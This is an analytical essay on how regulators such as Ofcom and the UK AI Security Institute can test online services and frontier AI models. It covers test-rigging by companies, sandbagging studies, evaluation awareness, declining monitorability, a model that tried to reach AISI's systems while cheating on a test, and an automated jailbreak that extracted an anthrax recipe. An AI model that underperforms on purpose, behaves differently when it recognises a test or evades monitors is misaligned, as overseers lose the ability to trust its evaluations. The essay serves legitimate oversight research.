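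In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, over hills and, in one case, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit, so the equipment and the roads probably did not cause the high readings. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

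For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its diesel cars' high emissions on the road, and a recall barely reduced them. In September 2015, after regulators had withheld approval of its next diesel models, it admitted that the cars had software that detected emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

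Volkswagen's cars passed the standard test even when California's regulators ran it themselves, because the trick worked on anyone who followed the published procedure. The engineers exposed it by departing from that procedure.

The reforms that followed changed both the test conditions and who could run the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions and would not reveal the details in advance. EU rules adopted in 2016 added an on-road test with portable equipment, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017. A manufacturer can still arrange this test, but traffic, weather and route vary too much for software to recognise the test easily. Since September 2020, national authorities in the EU have also had to check a minimum number of cars already on sale. The European Commission can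 test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that does not comply.

An online service could easily be programmed to detect a test and behave differently during it, for instance by applying a stricter filter to anything that arrives from its test server, or to any account that uploads thousands of files in an hour. A regulator can make the test harder for software to detect by varying the conditions, for example by spreading the files over several days and many accounts. However, when the provider's staff run the test, they know which files belong to it, and an employee could still change a setting that morning.

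### When people get a different version

A company can also mislead by submitting one version for testing and releasing another, without using hidden software. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that it had come second on LMArena. This public leaderboard shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by the users' votes. The model in second place was a different, experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this only briefly in its announcement.

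Users soon noticed that the model on the leaderboard wrote longer and chattier answers than the one they had downloaded. LMArena tightened its policy and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the same leaderboard, found that large providers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The study attributes some of the leaderboard's unreliability to concessions that its organisers gradually made to certain large providers.

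Picking the best of many scores misleads even if every score is reported accurately. Suppose a provider tests 27 equally good versions of a system, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would average about 20 points above the true level. A regulator can guard against this by demanding, along with the test, documents that list every version the provider tested and every score.

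A company may also give testers a more capable version than the one it releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. METR's result may therefore overstate what the released model can do, which is a safer error for a regulator than understating it. A model can also change quickly while keeping the same name. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after the model's launch. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a computer network that no model had completed before.

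#### Proving which version was tested

A cryptographic hash can show whether the live model has the same weights as the one the staff tested. The provider runs the tested model's weights through the hash function and gives the regulator the result, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so if the live model's fingerprint later matches, the weights are the same.

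Two systems with the same weights can behave differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights, so fingerprints of their weights would match. But Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cyber security. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model may take over the conversation. Anthropic tested this arrangement separately and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the older replacement model was less well behaved.

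The provider would have to record everything that affects an answer: the weights, the classifiers and their thresholds, the standing instructions added to each conversation, and any replacement model. The regulator could ask for this record on the day of the test and again, without warning, some weeks later. The regulator would still have to trust that the servers the provider checked were the ones answering the public.

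### Not trying hard enough

A provider can test the right version and still get a misleading result because its staff did not find out everything the model could do. Better elicitation can raise a score a great deal. In March 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their model had solved 29 per cent of a set of hacking exercises written for school students. That December Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported solving 95 per cent of the same set by using better prompts, ordinary hacking tools and several attempts at each exercise. Palisade also had newer models, so elicitation does not explain the whole gap. But someone who had read only the first result would have thought most of the exercises were beyond what models could do, nine months before Palisade reported solving nearly all of them.

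The provider's staff can also stop a test too early. As Shah reports, AISI's published comparison limited agents to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). AISI's experiments have gone up to 100 million, and the newest models gain the most from a higher limit.

A test with too few attempts can also mislead. The newer copy of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who tried once would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and one who tried three times would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing only failures (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). After seeing only failures, either tester could have honestly reported that the model could not complete the attack.

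A regulator can fix some of this in the notice by setting the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, and by asking for results at several budgets. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of the tasks with 2.5 million tokens, 35 per cent with 10 million and 50 per cent with 40 million. The score is still rising at the largest budget, so the regulator should treat 50 per cent as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the score had stayed at 50 per cent from 10 million tokens onwards, the regulator could be more confident that a larger budget would not help.

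The notice could also require the staff to use the same prompts and tools that the company's engineers use in their daily work, and to report the best score anyone at the company has obtained by any method. This would expose a provider that makes only a token effort for the regulator compared with what it does for its customers. But a notice can't require a technique that nobody has thought of yet. Palisade's methods were simple, and anyone could have written them into a notice in March 2024, but only after realising that they would matter.

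### Underperforming on purpose

A low score can also be the result of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A developer could train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks, or a model could do so without any person intending it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI found examples of sandbagging when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but said that this did not mean the model routinely deceives users.

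*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from AISI on how to catch sandbagging, describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the question contained a secret password. To prove that the ability was still there, each of these two models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to mislead the testers.

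The second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had made them. In 160 person-hours it classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. It was then given 80 more person-hours and allowed to train the models on up to 16 worked answers. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model normal.

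| Method | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and prompting | Studied the models' answers and tried different instructions | Missed a sandbagging model, and the odd habits made normal models look guilty |
| Probes | Used simple classifiers to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagging model, but habits such as double negatives set off false alarms |
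| Training on the same test | Trained each model on a single correct answer from the test in question | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but also improved some normal ones |
| Other training | Trained the models on different tasks, or trained them not to refuse | Neither removed the sandbagging nor revealed it |

Reading the answers did not reveal the sandbagging. The first team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like a real lack of ability.

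Training on a single correct answer removed the sandbagging but did not reliably identify it, because some normal models improved as well. This matters if a regulator wants to accuse a provider of rigging a test, since it then needs to know why the original score was low. For judging how dangerous the model is, the higher score is the relevant one, whether the low score came from sandbagging or from weak elicitation. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely do this training before they measure dangerous capabilities.

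The study covered only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers. The first team also built the sandbagging in directly, which may make it easier to remove than sandbagging that a model developed by itself. But built-in sandbagging may be harder to detect, because a model that reasons about underperforming could show this in its written reasoning.

Given these results, a clean review of transcripts is not very reassuring. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 500 transcripts of chemical and biological tests and 300 of cyber security tests on Mythos 5.1, and an AI grader rated none above 1 out of 10. Anthropic called the audit lightweight. It would probably catch a model that wrote down its intention to fail, but not one that imitated a weaker model as skilfully as those in AISI's contest.

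A regulator could order the provider's staff to train a copy of the model on a few worked answers that the regulator supplies, and to report the scores before and after. This would be a useful check on an honest provider whose model underperforms. But if the provider built in the underperformance, the regulator could hardly rely on the provider to remove it, and would need to train the model itself or appoint someone who could.

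### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests, but a frontier model can learn to detect tests from its training, without anyone programming it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave.

At first testers measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did so in 10 to 15 per cent of Anthropic's behavioural tests, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models, according to the online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, later found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments. In June 2026 Anthropic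 reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned possible testing significantly more often than earlier models.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore began using software to translate its models' internal activity into rough English descriptions. In one long test, Mythos 5.1 played a companion to a user who had become dependent on it. The conversation never mentioned a test, but the descriptions repeatedly did, long before the model briefly considered the possibility in its written reasoning.

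For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored each transcript by whether internal signs that the model was aware of being tested appeared to influence something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell whether to discount the good results slightly or almost entirely. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), thinks the awareness makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

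#### How much behaviour changes

A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

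The blogger had earlier been struck by how honest Fable 5.2 seemed, since it almost never cheated in most of a larger set of staged tasks. But it did exploit a flaw that an ordinary programming task happened to have in its scoring. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the blogger calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a provider could run the staged tasks, report an excellent score in good faith and still mislead the regulator about how the model behaves at work.

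A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 apparently treated a situation as fake and then took an action it was not permitted to take. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model always behaves worse in real use than in tests by some fixed amount. A model that takes risks because it thinks nothing is real might be more careful in ordinary use, or it might mistake a real system for a simulation.

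#### Why the written reasoning is becoming a weaker clue

Testers have learned much of what they know about evaluation awareness from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In May 2026, AISI warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report that drew on 25 expert interviews, that this and other means of oversight could weaken. By December, AISI had found in its own tests that the weakening had begun. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several of the properties that allow people to catch a model misbehaving. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that some of the decline was faster than they had expected.

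Newer models can generally solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over what they write. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model did not recognise that it was being tested. Even an official who watches the test may see all the reasoning the model wrote and still not see what determined its answer.

#### What helps

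More realistic tests make it somewhat harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. In one AISI study, four models from 2025 did little better than chance when researchers asked them to tell staged coding sessions from real ones. Anthropic now bases some tests on transcripts of real work inside the company, Business Standard reports, but Anthropic doesn't think realism alone is enough. Newer models may find clues that the 2025 models missed.

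A regulator could order the staff to run every task twice, as in the Fable experiment, once with a sentence telling the model that the task is a test and once without. A large gap between the scores would show that they depend on whether the model treats the task as a test. A small gap would be ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

The regulator could also ask how well the model could evade detection. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to do this, such as recognising a test and controlling its own written reasoning, and using the results to decide how much to trust tests of its behaviour. Developers already measure some of these abilities, so the regulator could often get the figures through a document demand.

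### Fixes that leave the provider in charge

Keeping the test data hidden until the test starts is probably the easiest general improvement. Ofcom shares draft notices and test criteria, which gives the provider's staff time to prepare for the questions. A regulator could disclose the format, the number of questions and a few samples, and send the remaining questions in an encrypted file. It would release the password when the staff were ready to start, perhaps during a video call.

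Hidden data can also reveal earlier tuning. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of 200 tasks that the provider has known for months, but only 55 per cent of 200 newly written tasks of the same difficulty. The gap of 25 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 34, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider has probably trained the model on the known tasks or on very similar ones.

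Short notice complements hidden data, since it gives staff less time to tune a system for the test. It would not have helped with Volkswagen, whose cars already had the software that cheated the test. It also makes elicitation harder, because staff have less time to find out how to get the best performance from a model. A regulator may therefore want to give little warning when testing safeguards and plenty when testing dangerous capabilities.

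Sampling from live use comes closest to putting portable equipment in a car. The provider would number its stored conversations or agent sessions from a past week, and the regulator would pick a thousand at random. The staff could not have prepared those sessions for inspection. Officials could compare the model's rate of misbehaviour in them with its rate in the provider's tests. They would need to protect users' privacy, and the sample would cover only what users happened to ask. If one conversation in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, a sample of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none. Live sampling is therefore suited to detecting everyday misconduct by agents, but the regulator would have to write its own questions to test the model's safeguards.

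The regulator should also ask which people or AI models built the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the systems that tested them. A model with harmful aims could in principle sabotage such a system. A notice could require the provider to name any model that wrote or graded the test, and to have people, or another developer's model, check a sample of the results.

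### What the provider's control makes impossible to check

None of these measures lets the regulator see what happens off the screen. A dishonest provider could fingerprint one server and test on another, or leave awkward sessions out of the numbered list. Criminal penalties for false information make this riskier for the staff involved, but a penalty deters only if someone can discover the lie. Outsiders could detect Volkswagen's cheating because anyone could buy one of its cars and drive it. They can check a public chatbot in much the same way, but not a model that the company uses only internally.

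The regulator also cannot make the provider's staff more inventive. It can set a budget, but the staff choose what to try next when an attempt fails. Their employer has an interest in a low score, and the regulator can keep that interest out of the test only by giving the work to someone else.

Evaluation awareness is different because it also affects tests run by a regulator, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem in its own tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. In an earlier study, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never set out to sabotage safety research on their own initiative. AISI described this as encouraging, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

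Tests run by governments can also produce misleadingly high scores. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in its capability tests, and that its count of the attempts was probably too low. One test was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. No harm resulted, but if the cheat had succeeded, the model would have appeared to have a skill it lacked.

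The provider may be better placed than the regulator to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It has real conversations from which to build convincing tests, and tools for looking inside the model that outsiders often lack. A regulator could reasonably order the provider to use both, and to hand over what the tools show along with the test scores. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that tests that look only at a model's answers have been valuable as a first assessment, but that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could undermine the evidence they provide. Having someone other than the provider run the tests would not solve this problem if the regulator still saw only the answers.

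## How Ofcom has tested X, Grok and other services itself

A remote viewing notice lets Ofcom watch a test without using the system itself. Ofcom can also open an account on a service and use it as anyone else would, which requires no special power. Its researchers did this first on social networks and app stores, then on pornography sites and AI chatbots. The provider doesn't choose or run these tests, and may not know which accounts belong to the researchers.

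### Whether Ofcom has ordered a test

There seems to be no public record of Ofcom ordering a provider to run a test under section 100 or sending a remote viewing notice. It may have done both without the public knowing, because it does not normally publish its information notices, and section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 keeps most of what it learns about a business confidential.

Ofcom applies that section strictly. In January 2026 someone asked it for records of its urgent contact with X (formerly Twitter) and whether X had submitted its compulsory assessment of the risks from illegal content. In its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom accepted that it held this information but refused to release it. It confirmed only that it had sent no contravention notices to X or to xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, and had not penalised X over the assessment. Since Ofcom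 won't reveal whether X submitted the assessment, it is unlikely to reveal that it ordered a test.

Some notices become public when a company ignores them. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a binding information request. If a company ran a test as Ofcom required, there would be no such fine to reveal the notice.

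### Tests through ordinary accounts

Ofcom is more open about the research it does itself. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), last updated in August 2026, describes several rounds of work, including some that had not yet begun when they were described. A separate *Transparency notice* (2026), from June, covers chatbots and regular research using accounts for invented teenagers.

| When | What Ofcom's researchers do | Purpose |
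|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Use accounts for invented people, including children, on several platforms | To learn how design affects users |
| Winter 2025/26 | Set up child accounts in app stores, through an agency | A report on children's use of app stores |
| February to March 2026 | Use X, and Grok within X | The investigation into X |
| From spring 2026 | Go through age checks on pornography sites | To decide whether to act against a site |
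| Summer 2026 | Send queries to search and generative AI interfaces | A report on content harmful to children |
| Summer to autumn 2026 | Use child accounts on X | Research separate from the investigation |
| From summer 2026 | Use a few platforms, if necessary through accounts that can't be traced to Ofcom | To check compliance with the duties on illegal content |
| Summer to end of 2026 | Talk to chatbots as invented teenagers and adults | To learn how chatbots respond to different users |

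A new account gives a recommendation algorithm little information, so in the first round the invented children's accounts followed or befriended others where necessary. The results depend on those choices, since a 13-year-old's account that follows football clubs will get a different feed from one that follows diet influencers. If the account following diet influencers is shown content that promotes eating disorders, Ofcom knows that the service shows such content to at least some accounts registered to children, but not how many real children see it.

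Ofcom also minimises contact with real users. This protects the users and the researchers, but it limits what Ofcom can learn from the accounts about strangers who approach children.

#### Age checks

For pornography sites, Ofcom planned a short pilot of one kind of age check on one service, followed by tests of other kinds on more sites. Researchers may sign up as invented people and go through the whole process. Ofcom tests a site only if it suspects that its age check is weak, so the failure rate will be a poor guide to pornography sites in general. This matters less for Ofcom's purpose, which is to decide whether to take informal or formal action against a particular site.

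An adult researcher can find out whether a site accepts a false date of birth or lets a visitor skip the age check. Software that estimates age from a face is much harder for that researcher to test, because it should let an adult in. Ofcom would need many faces of known ages, some just under 18. That is a good reason to order the provider to run its software on a dataset that Ofcom supplies.

#### Queries to AI interfaces

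Many AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). Ofcom's researchers planned to pay for access to several of these APIs and send queries that might produce content harmful to children. A script can send far more queries this way than a person can type, so the method is well suited to finding uncommon failures.

A model may answer differently through an interface than in the company's own app, where extra instructions and filters can apply. A harmful answer through the interface shows what a business building on the model could receive, but Ofcom would have to repeat the question in the app to learn what a child would see there.

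#### Accounts that can't be traced to Ofcom

If a platform could recognise Ofcom's accounts, it could deal with their complaints faster than other people's. Using accounts that the platform can't link to Ofcom reduces this risk, much as testing Volkswagens on ordinary roads instead of in the laboratory made it harder for their software to recognise an emissions test. Ofcom announced this research in advance but did not name the platforms. A company that suspects it is on the list can't pick out the researchers, so its best response is to treat everyone better.

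Ofcom has been more open about its work on X, which it has named. It has told X that it will use its own tests to check the figures X supplies. In May 2026 X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content, made through its UK reporting tool, within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. In October Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report. The figures met both targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal content.

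Ofcom has not described the tests, but even a small one could show that a service had greatly exaggerated its performance. Suppose that researchers report 40 posts and X reviews 28 of them (70 per cent) within 48 hours. If X's true rate were 85 per cent, it would review 28 or fewer in that time in only about 1 per cent of such tests. Ofcom would then have good grounds to demand the underlying records, as long as the 40 reports were typical of what users send. The test could not reliably distinguish a true rate of 80 per cent from one of 85.

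### The investigation into X

In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using Grok's account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation was to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks to its users and protected them from illegal content, and whether it had protected children from harmful content.

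Ofcom sent X binding information requests the week after it opened the case, and later sent more. It used its formal powers to examine how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content and how X decided how to act on reports. An outsider with an account could test the reporting tool, but would need X's records to learn how it assessed the risk or why a moderator left a post up.

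In February and March, Ofcom's researchers used its own accounts and devices to study X and Grok on X, but Ofcom has not published the findings. By 3 February X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to deal with the problem, so the researchers probably tested a different version from the one people had abused in January. They could check whether the measures worked, but to find out what Grok would have done before, Ofcom would need X's records or an older version of the system to test.

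The law also restricted what the researchers could ask for. It is illegal to possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, and from 6 February it was illegal to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Researchers could perhaps have tested Grok on photographs of consenting colleagues, but they could not have run the same test with photographs of children. Ofcom has not explained how it dealt with these restrictions.

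During the investigation, Ofcom found that under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved their user was an adult could still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It attributes the discovery only to its "evidence-gathering", so its researchers could have found the gap by using an unverified account, or X's answers to the formal requests could have revealed it.

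X changed its service immediately. By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, including the related duties on reporting and complaints. It stopped assessing the child safety duties without deciding whether X had breached them, and it may return to them if new information emerges. Ofcom is still monitoring X's age checks.

Children benefited sooner than they would have if Ofcom had waited for a final decision. But the public doesn't know how long the gap had existed or how many children could have used it, and other sites have no ruling to learn from. Speed seems a good enough reason to accept these drawbacks, since Ofcom can still pursue the deepfakes that led to the case.

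In early December the case was still open and Ofcom had announced no provisional decision against X. If Ofcom makes one, it will have to set out the evidence it relies on, and X can then respond. A published version of the decision might show whether Ofcom ordered any tests.

### Chatbots that the Act does not cover

Grok is also available as a separate service with its own app. Ofcom could investigate what people did with Grok on X, because X lets users share content with each other, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

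- Its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails one of these conditions is still only partly covered. If it searches the web, the Act's duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to what users encounter through the search. They generally don't apply to a picture the chatbot makes without searching, even in the same conversation, unless users can share it with each other on the service. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must use age checks.

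Ofcom still obtained changes to standalone Grok. In January xAI, now called SpaceXAI, restricted the creation and viewing of images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography made with Grok's image technology, and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots, such as Ani. Ofcom says it will monitor these restrictions. Its researchers can check all of them, including those that the Act might not allow Ofcom to impose, with an ordinary account and a UK connection.

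#### Whether the law has changed

The UK government promised on 16 February 2026 to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers do this by amending the Online Safety Act to extend its duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) that this only prepares for the change.

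In July the science and technology department (DSIT) reported in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most, and promised to act swiftly on the rest. Ministers had apparently not closed this gap by 24 November, when Ofcom still described some chatbots as outside the Act and the new duties as something the government "plans to introduce". Once those duties apply, Ofcom will probably be able to order tests from the companies concerned, because its notices can go to any provider of a regulated service.

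#### The chatbot research

Ofcom can already use chatbots itself without new regulations. In June it gave notice that it would study services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie. Researchers planned to create accounts for invented users, both adults and teenagers aged 13 to 17, and record how each chatbot handled sign-up, responded to prompts and applied its safety features. They would follow a set protocol so that differences between the answers given to teenage and adult accounts would be easier to attribute to the chatbot than to the researcher.

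Ofcom expected to finish the account tests by the end of 2026 and publish the results soon afterwards, but had apparently not published them by early December. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), released in November with a discussion paper on AI companions, is based on surveys. It reports that 81 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds use chatbots, which shows why the account tests matter, but surveys can't show how a chatbot answers a 14-year-old who asks about self-harm.

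### What an account can't show

Using an account gives Ofcom good evidence of what users encounter, because it is testing the live product with whatever filters the company has switched on that day. If a chatbot gives instructions for extreme dieting to an account posing as a teenager, the company would find it hard to argue that Ofcom tested the wrong version.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a harmful one, because researchers who hold 50 conversations have only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing harmful advice that comes up once in 200. They also can't see the settings that produced an answer. When a chatbot refuses a question, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks certain words, which a user could easily avoid. X's age-check gap appeared only under specific conditions, and researchers without access to the code would have to find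 such conditions by trial and error. After a few suspicious results, Ofcom would probably do better to use an information notice to ask how the system works.

The missing evidence is a more serious problem for frontier models. Ofcom can't open an account on an unreleased model, and a released model's refusals prevent Ofcom from seeing what it could do without them.

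## When the regulator has to run the test itself

A regulator can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and in the UK that access is still voluntary. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI published its findings six days later.

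Access can range from an ordinary login to tools that work directly on the model's weights. Deeper access lets testers answer harder questions, but it also exposes more of what the developer wants to protect.

### What each kind of access makes possible

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access to a model into three levels. Testers with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal state, or the ability to train it further. Testers with white-box access can inspect and change everything inside the model.

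#### Ordinary queries

A tester with only a login can realistically attack the safeguards, because most attackers would have no more access than that. The Indian Express describes a session in which AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

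A regulator that tests a model by querying it still needs some cooperation from the developer. Developers limit how many requests an account can send, which can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. Querying is also a poor way to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, a tester could send a million prompts without ever including it.

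#### A version with the safeguards removed

For a capability test, the developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, and switch off the classifiers that screen conversations. Testing the model with its safeguards on as well helps show how much public safety depends on them. If a model completes 30 of 50 chemistry tasks with its safeguards off and 2 of 50 with them on, it has the skill, and public safety depends on the safeguards. If it completes 2 of 50 either way, the safeguards matter much less. Someone with an ordinary account would see 2 of 50 in both cases.

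*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that a model's score without safeguards matters even if nobody outside the company is meant to use that version, because attackers have kept finding ways past safeguards. The score estimates the harm that a successful attacker could do.

Developers have provided this access voluntarily. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards for tests of biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that AISI could also use OpenAI's internal safety monitoring models. Testers who have the separate parts can work out which layer stopped an attack.

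#### The model's written reasoning

The developer can show testers the model's full written reasoning, while the public might see only a summary. Testers can then compare this reasoning with the model's answers to users. Using this comparison, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to give answers that misrepresented its reasoning.

The full text can also help show whether a model is holding back, as it did in METR's review of GPT-5, though it is weaker evidence for newer models.

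#### Further training

Testers who can train the model on their own examples may bring out abilities that prompts miss. In AISI's sandbagging contest, training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's methods in October 2024, which included further training, better prompts, software tools and attempts to break the safeguards. AISI kept the tasks for this work separate from those in the final test, because a model that has practised on the test will look more capable than it is.

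Developers that sell further training as a service may screen the examples that customers submit. A regulator would need them to turn this screening off for its own examples, which would often be about the dangerous subjects the screening is meant to catch.

At a similar depth of access, testers can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a model answers "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 2,000 times, a tester who sees only the answers has to ask about 6,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one "yes" (1 − 0.9995^6000 ≈ 0.95). With log-probabilities, the tester can read the probability of a "yes" from a single query. This works less well for long answers, where the harm depends on hundreds of words together.

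#### The weights

Tools that work directly on the weights let testers watch and alter the model's internal activity as it answers, and calculate which inputs are most likely to make the safeguards fail. According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks of this kind have uncovered dangerous behaviour that queries missed entirely. But the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried these methods on a closed model.

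A regulator rarely needs its own copy of the weights to run a test. The developer can keep them on its servers and let testers use the tools through an interface, or testers can work at the developer's offices.

#### Enough time

Deep access is of little use to testers without enough time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

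AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with hand-made elicitation took one to two weeks, and full expert attacks took several weeks. A tester with less than a week can therefore do little beyond automated tests, and AISI warned against making strong claims from those alone. But during a longer test period, the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test an older version.

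### When watching is not enough

Running a test takes a regulator far more resources than watching one, so it is justified only when better drafting of the notice wouldn't solve the problem. There are four such circumstances.

#### The state won't share the questions

Some of the best test questions reveal what the state knows. For example, anyone who reads a question about the hardest step in making a nerve agent learns which step is hardest. AISI explains that working out how an AI model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them. Anthropic agrees that governments bring expertise in intelligence and threat analysis to testing.

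A regulator can send the questions in an encrypted file, but the provider's staff will be able to read them once the test starts. To keep them secret, officials running the test on the provider's servers would have to make the provider switch off its logs, as the European Commission can. Otherwise, the regulator would have to move the model to computers it controls.

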